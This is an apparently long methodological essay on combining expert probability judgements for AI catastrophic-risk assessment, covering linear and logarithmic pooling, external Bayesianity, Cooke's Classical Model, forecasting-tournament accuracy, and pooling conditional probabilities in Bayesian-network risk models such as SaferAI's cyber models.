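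It isn't obvious which kind of agreement is right when people receive the same information. Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that an experience should always multiply the odds by the same factor. Daniel Garber objected that looking at the same blurred image repeatedly would then make someone certain of what it showed. Wagner replied that only the first look teaches us anything, so every later look has a factor of 1. Likewise, if an expert reads the newspaper's story again in three other papers that copied it, each copy has a factor of 1.

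*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* raises the further objection that the new probability of an event can depend on someone's beliefs about other matters. Expert B might think the newspaper unreliable and give its story a ratio of only 4, while Expert A stays at 9. This is a dispute about evidence, like the one over the test. The logarithmic pool again combines the two ratios, giving 6 and a pooled probability of 0.323 for H.

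Jeffrey conditioning can also fail for a single expert. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) finds that, unless we model how the information reaches us, the method is safe only under strict conditions on that process. Suppose the newspaper's source works for the developer and is twice as likely to speak out if the model really does help attackers, whatever the result was. The story is then evidence about H as well as about the result, so it changes the probability of H given a positive result, which Jeffrey conditioning holds fixed. Taking this into account raises the pooled probability of H from 0.370 to 0.540.

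An assessor might also treat a colleague's opinion as uncertain evidence, by pooling it with their own probability for one event and using Jeffrey conditioning to revise their other probabilities. Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Jeffrey Pooling* that among the standard rules only "upco", which is the multiplicative pool for a yes/no question, makes the order of consulting colleagues irrelevant. Under upco, a colleague who says 0.8 always multiplies the assessor's odds by 4. Under an equally weighted logarithmic pool, the same opinion multiplies the odds by 4 if the assessor is at 0.2 and by 2 if the assessor is at 0.5. But upco treats every colleague's opinion as new evidence, so if two colleagues have both read the newspaper story, the assessor will count it twice.

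## Should the evidence change how much each expert counts?

Updating a linear pool on one positive evaluation raises Expert A's weight from 0.5 to 0.798, because A gave the result a higher probability than Expert B did. Whether the assessor should accept this change depends on what the original 0.5 meant. *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool* (Genest and McConway, 1990) reviews several meanings statisticians have proposed, and the right response to new evidence differs between them.

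### What a weight can mean

A weight can represent an expert's fair share of influence. If a ministry asks two agencies for one expert each and promises them an equal say, each expert's weight of 0.5 works like a vote. People don't lose part of their vote because an evaluation's result surprised them, so the weights should stay equal.

A weight can also measure skill. *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling* notes that philosophers usually take a weight to express something like a decision maker's trust in an expert, and supply it from outside the model. Trust can reasonably rise after a good forecast, but to work out by how much, the assessor needs a view about how often skilled experts forecast well. Suppose the weight is the probability that an expert is the better forecaster of the two, and the better forecaster gives the actual result the higher probability 60% of the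 time. Expert A did so here, so A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Averaging the experts' posteriors with the new weights gives H a probability of 0.589. If the assessor used 75% instead of 60%, A's weight would rise to 0.75.

Finally, a weight can be the probability that an expert's distribution is the true one, which Koliander and colleagues call a veridical probability. This meaning justifies the reweighting that occurs when pooling comes before updating, since it implies that the positive result had a probability of 0.45 if A is right and 0.114 if B is right. The other two meanings don't justify it, because neither implies that the result had a probability of 0.45 if A deserves the weight.

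Calling a probability of 0.5 "true" makes more sense for a class of AI models than for the one being assessed, since H is either true or false of that model. On this reading, Expert A thinks that half of all AI models like this one materially help attackers, and Expert B thinks that one in fifty do. An assessor who pools before updating therefore acts as if one of these two figures must be exactly right.

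### Three results in a row

Suppose the same AI model has three positive evaluations, each with the original likelihoods, and the results are independent given whether H is true.

| Positive results | Expert A's weight after pooling first | Pool first | Update first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.738 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.935 | 0.957 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.994 | 0.955 |

After three results, the two orders give nearly the same probability, because by then Expert B is also fairly sure that H is true. But Expert A now has 0.96 of the weight, which matters if the assessor reuses these weights elsewhere. If the experts again say 0.5 and 0.02 about a new AI model, the new weights give a pooled probability of 0.48, compared with 0.26 under equal weights.

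The three evaluations count as little more than one success for Expert A, because they all bear on a single question the experts disagreed about, whether this AI model helps attackers. Even if the assessor became certain that H was true, A's weight would rise only to 0.5/0.52, or 0.962. The assessor would need results from many models to find out whether half or one fiftieth of AI models help attackers.

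### Why the weights collapse

Suppose the assessor eventually learns the truth about 50 AI models, and 10 of them helped attackers. The true share was about 0.2, so Expert A's 0.5 and Expert B's 0.02 were both wrong. Each model that helped attackers multiplies A's weight relative to B's by 0.5/0.02, or 25, and each of the others multiplies it by 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. Over the 50 models these factors multiply to about 195, so A has 0.995 of the weight and the pooled probability for the next model is 0.498. The assessor is now almost certain of A's figure, which is about two and a half times the true share.

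The collapse happens because each outcome multiplies the ratio between the weights by the ratio of the probabilities the experts gave that outcome. If one expert does even slightly better on average, the ratio between the weights grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. This is a correct use of Bayes' rule, but the assessor gave no probability to both experts being wrong, so updating can only shift weight toward the less wrong of the two.

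If the experts are equally wrong, chance determines which one gains more weight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, imagine two experts who say that a coin has a 0.8 and a 0.2 probability of landing heads. Each head multiplies the first expert's relative weight by 4, and each tail divides it by 4. If the coin is fair, the equally weighted average of 0.5 is correct, but 52 heads in 100 tosses are enough to give the first expert 256 times the weight of the second. In about three quarters of all sequences of 100 tosses, one expert ends up with at least 256 times the other's weight.

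One remedy is to update the weights more slowly, by raising the ratio of the experts' predictive probabilities to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives the pool-first answer and a power of 0 gives the update-first answer. After one positive evaluation, a power of one half gives 0.638, between the two. A good reason to use a lower power is that the outcomes share causes. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, because many of them asked about the same region, period or quantity. An assessor whose outcomes are similarly related might therefore use a power of about 0.6. But slower updating only delays the point at which one expert has nearly all the weight. With a power of 0.1, Expert A's weight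 after 50 AI models would be 0.629 instead of 0.995, but it would reach 0.995 after 500 models with the same share of helpful ones.

The other remedy is to choose the weights that make the combination predict well, without trying to determine which expert is right. In the example with 50 models, weights of 0.375 on Expert A and 0.625 on Expert B give a pooled probability of 0.2, which matches the record. Expert B gets more weight despite predicting worse alone, because B's low figure is needed to correct A's high one.

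Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show how to learn such weights as outcomes arrive. They use proper scoring rules, under which honest reporting gives forecasters the best expected score. Each rule has a matching pool. The linear pool matches the quadratic rule, which depends on the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the logarithmic pool matches the logarithmic rule, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. With a matching pair, the combination's score has no misleading local peaks as the weights vary, so the aggregator can shift the weights a little after each outcome towards values that would have scored better. If scores are bounded, the total shortfall compared with the best fixed weights in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions,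 so the average shortfall per question shrinks towards zero. This guarantee doesn't cover the logarithmic rule, whose penalty for giving a very low probability to something that happens has no limit. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz (2018) also argue for basing weights on this kind of shortfall, which they call regret.

Weights learned this way need a supply of resolved questions, and an assessor of rare harms may have very few.

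### Treating the experts' statements as data

A more thorough approach, often called supra-Bayesian pooling, uses no weights. The decision maker starts with a personal prior for H and treats the experts' statements as evidence, just like an evaluation result. This requires a likelihood for those statements, meaning how probable they would be if H were true and if H were false.

Let S stand for the experts' statements before the evaluation and E for its result. The decision maker's odds are then

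$$\frac{P(H \mid S,E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid S,E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S,H)}{P(E \mid S,\text{not-}H)}$$

Suppose the decision maker's prior is 0.2, or odds of 0.25. Experience suggests that Expert A gives a probability near 0.5 for 40% of AI models that help attackers and 20% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 2. Expert B gives a probability near 0.02 for 10% of the models that help attackers and 50% of the others, a ratio of 0.2. If the two experts' statements are independent given H, together they lower the odds to 0.1, a probability of 0.091. The evaluation result then multiplies the odds by 8, raising them to 0.8, a probability of 0.444.

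The decision maker can account for the experts' statements and the result in either order. Multiplying P(S | H) by P(E | S, H) gives the probability of both the statements and the result if H is true, and so does multiplying P(E | H) by P(S | E, H). The interviews can also take place after the evaluation, as long as the decision maker knows the result and the likelihood ratio the experts used, and can therefore recover their original answers.

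Yang's objection to requiring the same answer whether pooling comes before or after updating doesn't apply here, because it concerned a decision maker who hears only the revised probabilities. Recording both the prior probabilities and the evidence avoids that loss of information.

The drawback of this approach is that the decision maker must specify a likelihood for the experts' statements. If Expert B said 0.02 about every AI model, whether or not it helped attackers, B's statement would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the final probability would be 0.8 instead of 0.444. To judge which is right, the decision maker would need a history of B's forecasts for AI models whose effect on attackers later became known, and few such cases exist.

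The experts' statements are also unlikely to be independent. If nine experts each give an answer in one of ten ranges, there are a billion possible combinations, and a full model assigns each one a probability under each hypothesis. Neyman and Roughgarden describe the fully general model as computationally intractable because it has to account for every dependence between the experts. *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling* builds on one shortcut, from Genest and Schervish, who showed in 1985 that a decision maker can update on an expert's opinion without assigning a probability to everything the expert might have said. The decision maker still has to supply a prior, so two decision makers can reach different probabilities from the same panel.

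### Weights from track records

The best-tested way of basing weights on skill is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Before giving their estimates for the questions of interest, experts answer checkable seed questions, as they did in the steel-flow study. In one food-safety study, a seed question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

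For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the true answers will lie between the outer values, half of them on each side of the middle one. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the stated chances were correct. A second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. The analyst sets the cutoff where the resulting linear pool scores best on the seed questions, so the weights depend partly on how well the pool performs.

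Early evidence for performance weights was weaker than it looked. They outscored equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but as Dong and colleagues point out, the comparison used the same seed questions and the same score that had determined the weights. Colson and Cooke addressed the first problem by calculating the weights from 80% of the seed questions and testing the pool on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 newer studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good.

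*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the studies because they produced considerably narrower, more informative ranges. They were slightly less well calibrated on the held-back questions, with an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

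These comparisons still use the method's own score. Another measure is how close the middle of the pooled distribution is to the truth. Colson and Cooke report that in an earlier analysis of older studies, performance weights came closer than equal weights in 74% of 75 million predictions on held-back questions.

Other researchers found smaller advantages for performance weights, or none. Colson and Cooke review two analyses that left out one seed question at a time. In one, performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could be due to chance. In the other, the two did not differ significantly across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased. In the coin example, with equal numbers of heads and tails, leaving out one tail gives the expert who expected heads four times the other's weight, and the pool must then predict a tail.

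Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ only by chance. They randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average statistical accuracy would exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. The researchers estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, and that in the others some experts were better at judging their own uncertainty.

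Identifying those experts is harder. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments, while a typical study has about ten seed questions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them had a weight of 1 for some choices of questions and 0 for others. The problem is worse when seed questions depend on each other because of shared causes. In Calleo's simulations with dependent questions, the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, although the test should reject only 5%.

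Concentrating the weight on one expert can still work well. In the 49 studies, performance weights beat equal weights by a factor of 2.0 when the best expert got all the weight, and by 1.4 otherwise. In the coin example, the weight ends up on a bad expert because both experts are bad, but a panel with one very good member may do well to rely on that person.

### Does accuracy carry over to catastrophic risk?

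The Classical Model's tests show that skill at some questions in a field predicts skill at similar ones. An assessor of catastrophic risk has to extrapolate further, from questions that resolve within a few years to events that may never happen.

The most direct evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 tournament of domain experts and superforecasters described earlier. Between June and October, its 169 participants estimated the probabilities of short- and long-term events and tried to persuade each other. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the domain experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not change either group's forecasts much. If one group had been clearly better at short-term forecasts, an assessor would have had a reason to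 favour its long-term ones.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual participants did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing between the groups could have.

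The two groups are close to level over all 38 questions, but the domain experts did better on the AI questions. They assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks, while the superforecasters assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The domain experts also gave the Mathematical Olympiad result nearly four times the superforecasters' probability. If we start with equal weights and treat the four outcomes as independent, the ratios of the domain experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' multiply to about 65, which gives the domain experts 0.985 of the weight. But all four outcomes reflect one surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. If we count them as a single outcome by taking the geometric average of the ratios, the domain experts' weight is only 0.74.

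The Forecasting Research Institute found a near-zero correlation between participants' accuracy on 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Accurate participants didn't hold systematically different views from inaccurate ones, though random error in scores based on so few questions would hide a weak relationship. The finding also doesn't prove that forecasting skill fails to carry over to long-term risks, because nobody can yet score the long-term forecasts.

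More recent forecasts have the same problem. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 10% probability of this happening by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and 2% if it progresses slowly. The survey also asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which come out every year and could serve as seed questions for a model of cyber risk. But these forecasts are also conditional on how fast AI will have progressed by 2030, so the assessor couldn't know which to score until then.

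### Revising the weights of a logarithmic pool

External Bayesianity may seem to prevent a logarithmic pool from reflecting how well its experts predict. If Expert A correctly predicts one result after another and Expert B doesn't, a pool that began with equal weights still gives each expert a weight of one half.

External Bayesianity requires only that updating on evidence about H not change the weights by itself. The assessor can still change them in a separate, declared step. If A's record on other AI models justifies a weight of 0.6, the pooled probability of H before the evaluation rises from 0.125 to 0.174. The positive result then raises it to 0.628, and updating each expert before pooling with the new weights gives the same figure. Because the steps are separate, a reader can see that the evaluation alone would have raised the probability to 0.533, and can accept the evaluation while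 rejecting the new weights. The assessor needs each expert's individual answer to change the weights, because the new pooled probability can't be calculated from the original 0.125 alone.

Basing the new weights on how the experts did on other questions is safer than basing them on the evaluation itself. When a weight is the probability that an expert's distribution is the true one, Bayes' rule shows how a single result should change both the probability of H and the weight. A logarithmic weight is an exponent, and no similar argument shows how much one surprising result should change it.

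Carvalho and colleagues learn the weights of a logarithmic pool from the same data, by giving the weights a prior distribution and updating it. They warn that the data may not identify the weights. In the extreme case, when two experts agree, every choice of weights gives the same pool.

This method also makes the order matter again, because averaging over uncertain weights is a linear pool of logarithmic pools, and updating reweights those pools just as it reweights the experts in a linear pool. Suppose the assessor thinks that Expert A's weight is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. With a weight of 0.25, the pooled probability of H rises from 0.051 before the evaluation to 0.302 after it. With a weight of 0.75, it rises from 0.274 to 0.751. The positive result had a probability of 0.292 under the 0.75 weight and 0.136 under the 0.25 weight, so it raises the probability that 0.75 is the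 right weight from 0.5 to 0.682. The final probability of H is then 0.609. If the assessor had updated the experts first and then averaged the two pools equally, it would have been 0.527.

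## Pooling conditional probabilities inside a risk model

Most examples so far involved pooling opinions about a single hypothesis, but a risk model needs a conditional probability for each step. An analyst can pool the answers to each question separately and put the results into the model, or pool the experts' full distributions over possible outcomes. Separate pooling is simpler, but for some kinds of evidence it also determines whether pooling comes before updating.

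### Two steps, pooled separately or together

Suppose an attack has two steps. C now means that attackers gain access to a system, and H means that harm follows, which is impossible without access. Expert A gives C a probability of 0.9 and H, given C, a probability of 0.5. Expert B gives 0.1 for C and 0.1 for H given C. The experts have equal weights.

Linear pooling of the two steps separately gives C a probability of 0.5 and H, given C, a probability of 0.3, so harm has a probability of 0.15. Pooling whole distributions means first working out each expert's probabilities for the three possible worlds:

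| | Access and harm | Access, no harm | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Expert B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Linear, separate steps | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Linear, whole distributions | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic, separate steps | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic, whole distributions | 0.118 | 0.354 | 0.528 |

The two linear figures for harm, 0.15 and 0.23, differ before any evidence has arrived. Linear pooling of whole distributions is like picking one expert at random and using that expert's numbers for the entire attack, as SaferAI's simulation does. Pooling each step separately is like picking an expert afresh at each step, so it can combine A's high probability of access with B's low probability of harm. The gap between the two results is the covariance between the experts' answers at the two steps, here 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

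The covariance can also be negative. If one expert gives 0.9 for access and 0.1 for harm given access, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, both put the probability of harm at 0.09. Pooling the two steps separately gives 0.25. That might be sensible if the assessor thinks each expert could be right about one step and wrong about the other, but it changes a figure the experts agree on.

*Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions* (Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen, 2018) compares the two approaches on a model of how passengers find their way around airports. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that depend directly on it and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. It has 49 variables, and 99 survey respondents supplied the probabilities. Averaging the responses for each table entry, which the researchers describe as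 the most common method, gave passengers a 0.806 probability of finding their way effectively. Running a separate network for each respondent and averaging the results gave 0.752. The probability of good visual signs and displays was 0.709 with the first method and 0.819 with the second.

Averaging table entries keeps the network's independence structure, because the averaged tables go back into the same diagram and every independence the diagram implies still holds. Farr and colleagues say that averaging loses this structure, which seems mistaken. Linear pooling of whole distributions, however, can lose independence. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 1999) gives an example in which one person assigns two independent events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another assigns them 0.8 and 0.6. The average probability that both happen is 0.365, but the product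 of the averages is 0.358, so the events are not independent in the pooled distribution.

### Evidence at the start of the chain

If the assessor learns that attackers have gained access, separate linear pooling gives a probability of harm of 0.30, the pooled figure for the second step. Updating before pooling gives the same answer, because Expert A's probability of harm becomes 0.5 and Expert B's becomes 0.1, which average 0.30. Pooling the whole distributions and then updating gives 0.23/0.50, or 0.46.

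Expert A thought access nine times as probable as Expert B did, so updating the whole-distribution pool raises A's weight to 0.9. With separate pooling, the simulation picks an expert independently at each step, so the weights at the second step stay equal.

An analyst who averages the experts' probabilities at each step has therefore chosen, perhaps unknowingly, to update before pooling when the evidence concerns the start of the chain. This is reasonable if the experts' skill at judging access is a poor guide to their skill at judging harm, but not if B's surprise shows that B misunderstands attackers in general.

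### Evidence at the end of the chain

Suppose instead that the assessor learns that no harm occurred, but not whether the attackers gained access. Using the table above, separate linear pooling gives access (C) a probability of 0.35/0.85, or 0.412. Pooling whole distributions first gives 0.27/0.77, or 0.351. If the experts update first, Expert A's probability of access falls from 0.9 to 0.818 and Expert B's from 0.1 to 0.091, and the average of the updated probabilities is 0.455.

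In this case, separate pooling gives a different result from both pooling before updating and pooling after updating. The experts disagree about the probability that access would cause no harm, with Expert A saying 0.5 and Expert B saying 0.9. Each expert would update using their own figure, but separate pooling replaces both figures with their average, 0.7, before anyone updates.

| | Harm, after learning of access | Access, after learning of no harm |
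|---|---|---|
| Linear, separate steps | 0.30 | 0.412 |
| Linear, whole distributions, pool first | 0.46 | 0.351 |
| Linear, update first | 0.30 | 0.455 |
| Logarithmic, separate steps | 0.25 | 0.429 |
| Logarithmic, whole distributions, either order | 0.25 | 0.401 |

Logarithmic pooling of the whole distributions gives 0.401 in both orders, as the proof for a single distribution guarantees. Pooling each step logarithmically before updating gives 0.429, but if the experts update first and the assessor then pools their probabilities for access, the result is 0.401. An assessor can therefore use an externally Bayesian formula at every step and still get a result that depends on the order of pooling and updating.

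The two logarithmic methods both give 0.25 for the probability of harm given access, but they give different probabilities of access. Pennock and Wellman show that this pattern is general. The last step in a chain can be pooled alone, because conditioning on everything before it leaves only that step uncertain. Earlier steps can't be pooled alone, because the logarithmic pool of whole distributions also gives less weight to outcomes when the experts disagree about what follows them. Here the experts' disagreement about harm multiplies the pooled odds of access by √(0.5 × 0.1) + √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.894, which lowers the odds from 1 to 0.894 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.472. Pennock and Wellman's method for calculating the remaining tables therefore works backwards from the last step.

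### The direction of the questions

The results of separate pooling also depend on which question comes first. Suppose the assessor asks the experts for the probability of harm, and then for the probability of access given that there was no harm. The averages are 0.23 and 0.455, which give a probability of access of 0.58, although the experts' own probabilities of access average 0.5.

The effect of evidence also reverses. Learning that no harm occurred now gives 0.455, the update-first answer, while learning of access gives a 0.397 probability of harm, which matches neither the update-first nor the pool-first answer. Each expert's distribution is the same whichever way the assessor asks.

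Pennock and Wellman prove that the problem extends beyond averaging. A rule must copy one expert if it pools each table separately, gives the same result whichever way the arrows point, and adopts any distribution that all the experts share. The rule has to pool the first variable in a diagram without regard to the others, which is marginalisation, and the last variable after conditioning on the others, which is external Bayesianity. If any variable could come first or last, the rule would need both properties, and only copying one expert provides them.

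An assessor can avoid this result by accepting that the direction matters and giving a reason for choosing one. In an attack, access comes before harm, so the questions have a natural order.

### Conditional external Bayesianity

Faria and Smith take this approach. They think the argument that a pool must work on whole distributions is weak, because an expert may know much more about some variables than others. Their standard, conditional external Bayesianity, requires the pooling of each conditional distribution in the model to be externally Bayesian for a restricted class of evidence.

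The experts must share a diagram, but they can disagree about the probabilities. They must agree on the order of the variables and on each variable's parents, the earlier variables that affect it directly. They must also agree that, once the parents are known, the other earlier variables don't affect the variable's probabilities. Faria and Smith assume that nobody gives a possible outcome a probability of zero. The zero for harm without access breaks this assumption, but both experts agree on it, so there is nothing to pool.

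The diagram also has to be decomposable, meaning that an arrow must join any two variables that are parents of the same variable. Suppose that harm requires both a skilled attacker and an unpatched system, and that the experts think skill and patching are independent. News that no harm occurred would make them dependent, because learning that the system was unpatched would then suggest that the attacker was unskilled. Adding an arrow between skill and patching makes the diagram decomposable, but it gives up the independence claim that all the experts accepted.

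The same structure causes trouble for logarithmic pools of whole distributions. Suppose both experts treat attacker skill and an unpatched system as independent, each with probability 0.5, and disagree only about the probability of harm when both are present, which one puts at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. An equally weighted pool then lowers the probability of a skilled attacker from 0.5 to 0.444 and makes skill and patching dependent.

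Faria and Smith call the permitted evidence a cutting likelihood. It is a product of one factor per variable, each depending only on that variable and its parents. When evidence bears on a variable, its parents' values must also be known already, as in an experiment where researchers set those values.

For example, suppose investigators have confirmed access, and then an alarm goes off that is eight times as probable if harm is under way as if it is not. The logarithmic pool for the second step rises from 0.25 to 0.727 whether the assessor pools first or the experts update first. The linear pool gives 0.774 if the assessor pools first and 0.680 if the experts update first. Linear pooling of each step separately thus makes the order irrelevant for news about access, but not for news about harm itself.

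If the evidence meets these conditions, each row of each table must be a logarithmic pool with weights that sum to one, possibly multiplied by a fixed factor. The factor disappears if the pool has to respect unanimity. As with the theorem for a single distribution, the proof only works for variables with at least four possible values, so other rules, such as the median, also qualify for yes/no steps.

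### Different weights for different steps

The main practical gain from pooling conditional probabilities is that an expert's weight can change from one step to the next, whereas a logarithmic pool of whole distributions gives each expert a single weight. If Expert A specialises in breaking into systems and Expert B in what follows, the assessor might give A a weight of 0.75 for access and 0.25 for harm given access. The pooled probabilities are then 0.75 for access and 0.161 for harm given access, so the probability of harm is 0.121. If A had a weight of 0.75 at both steps, the probability of harm would be 0.275.

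The weights can also depend on the values of a variable's parents. For example, if attackers can get in by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw, a phishing specialist could have more weight in the phishing row of the harm table and less in the software flaw row. The assessor must choose these weights before the evidence arrives, but doesn't need to know how the attackers will get in.

*Graphical Bayesian models in multivariate expert judgements and conditional external Bayesianity* (Faria, 1996) gives conditions under which linear pools also meet the conditional standard.

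### What happens to the whole model

Evidence about a later step also changes the probabilities of earlier ones. Faria and Smith prove, in a limited form, that pools that are externally Bayesian at each step make the whole model externally Bayesian. The group must update backwards from the last variable, and at each stage it must use the likelihood that its own pooled tables imply for the preceding variable.

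In the pooled table, the probability of no harm is 0.75 with access and 1 without it, so the group's likelihood ratio for access given the no-harm report is 0.75. If both experts accept this ratio, Expert A's odds of access fall from 9 to 6.75 and Expert B's from 1/9 to 1/12. The geometric average of their odds is then 0.75, a probability of 0.429, which is the same result the assessor got by pooling each step and then updating.

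Expert A thinks the ratio is 0.5, and Expert B thinks it is 0.9. If they use their own figures, as Bayes' rule requires, the pooled probability is 0.401. The group gets the same answer in both orders only because the experts update on a number that neither believes. An assessor who does the arithmetic for them can easily apply that number, but if the experts revise their own forecasts after reading the report, the two orders will give different answers.

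Faria and Smith acknowledge that the whole model is strictly externally Bayesian only when no arrows connect its variables. This case is still useful because the variables can be rates rather than events in one attack. For example, they can be the share of attacks that gain access and the share of those that cause harm, and an expert may well think that learning one rate would reveal nothing about the other.

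### Which evidence about AI systems qualifies

A trial in which researchers give participants access to an AI model and count how many cause harm with its help fits the conditions well, because its result depends only on the second rate, r. Suppose Expert A's distribution for r is proportional to r⁴(1 − r)⁴, which has a mean of 0.5, and Expert B's is proportional to (1 − r)⁸, which has a mean of 0.1. An equally weighted logarithmic pool averages the exponents to get r²(1 − r)⁶, with a mean of 0.3. If 8 of 20 participants cause harm, updating adds 8 to the exponent of r and 12 to the exponent of 1 − r. Pooling before or after updating gives r¹⁰(1 − r)¹⁸, with a mean of 0.367.

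A red-team exercise that records every step gives a likelihood that separates into one factor for each step's success rate. If the testers get through the first step and fail at the second, that counts as one success for the first rate and one failure for the second. The exercise doesn't have to reach the end, as long as the record of any step includes the steps before it. Statisticians call this ancestral sampling, and *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (2015) notes that likelihoods separate in this way when sampling is either complete or ancestral.

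Incident data often fail this test because of how people collect them. Suppose 100 break-ins lead to 30 cases of harm, and investigators examine all 30 but only 10 of the others. Harm then appears in 30 of the 40 break-ins in their files, or 75%, when the true rate is 30%. The chance that a break-in is in the files depends on what happened after it, so the files aren't a representative sample of what follows access.

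Even a complete count of harmful incidents doesn't determine the access rate and the harm rate separately. If 9% of attempted attacks cause harm, the access rate could be 0.9 and the harm rate 0.1, or the other way round, or both could be 0.3. Once the count is known, evidence that one rate is high is also evidence that the other is low, so the rates are no longer independent, and updating each one separately can't capture this dependence.

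The assessor can still use the count by updating the two rates jointly. If every expert thinks the rates are independent and each expert's weight is the same at both steps, pooling the rates separately with a logarithmic pool is the same as pooling the joint distributions. Updating the joint distribution on the count then gives the same result whether the assessor pools before or after the update. The assessor must then keep the joint distribution, because two separate pooled rates would no longer describe it.

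*A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (Leonelli, Barons and Smith, 2018) shows how large the error from separate updating can be. One panel of experts judges whether a food has become poisonous, and another judges whether checks would miss it. In a sample of 100 items, 50 are poisonous and the checks fail for 50, but only five are both poisonous and missed by the checks. If each panel sees only its own total, the combined model gives a probability of 0.25 that poisonous food reaches the public. Someone who saw the full table would estimate about 0.05.

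They prove that, when the panels' quantities start out independent, separate updating remains correct if and only if the likelihood is a product with one factor for each panel. They therefore recommend that the panels agree in advance on which evidence to admit, much as medical reviewers set rules for which trials to include. In an AI risk model divided between specialist teams, such a rule would let each team update on its own trials, while incident counts would go to whoever maintains the joint model.

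When two teams' models share a quantity, such as the number of active attackers, but each team has separate data about it, there is no common likelihood for external Bayesianity to apply to. Goudie, Presanis and colleagues' *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2018) proposes pooling only the models' priors for the shared quantity, then using each data set once, through the model it belongs to. The paper's example combines two models of the A/H1N1 influenza pandemic that both give a prior for a lower bound on intensive-care admissions. The method can give misleading results if the models strongly conflict, so two teams whose data imply very different numbers of attackers should find out why before they combine their models.

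## Benchmark results and incident counts in AI risk models

In SaferAI's cyber models, the assessor uses a new benchmark score only to choose among answers that the experts have already given. A count of real attacks is different because some experts thought that count more likely than others did, so pooling their probabilities before updating on it can give a different result from pooling them afterward.

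### How a benchmark score enters the model

SaferAI's cyber risk models of December 2025 cover nine types of attack. The nine human experts worked on the model for ransomware attacks on small businesses, which has ten factors, such as the number of attackers. For each factor, they considered five benchmark tasks in order of difficulty and gave an estimate for an AI system whose abilities stopped at each one. Such a system solves that task and the easier ones but usually fails at the harder ones. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues count a task as solved if the system succeeds more than nine times out of ten.

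Each expert therefore gives one answer for every level of ability. Murray and colleagues put the benchmark level at the start of a Bayesian network, so that every later quantity depends on it. The analyst fixes the level if it is known, and gives it a probability distribution if it is uncertain or if attackers use several AI systems. The simulation then uses one randomly chosen expert at a time, which produces a linear pool with equal weights.

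Given this design, it probably doesn't matter whether the analyst pools before or after updating on a new score. Updating a linear pool changes the weights only if the experts gave the evidence different predictive probabilities, and none of these experts said how probable any score was. When the analyst puts a distribution on the benchmark level, it is the same whichever expert the simulation picks, so replacing it with an actual score leaves each expert with a ninth of the weight.

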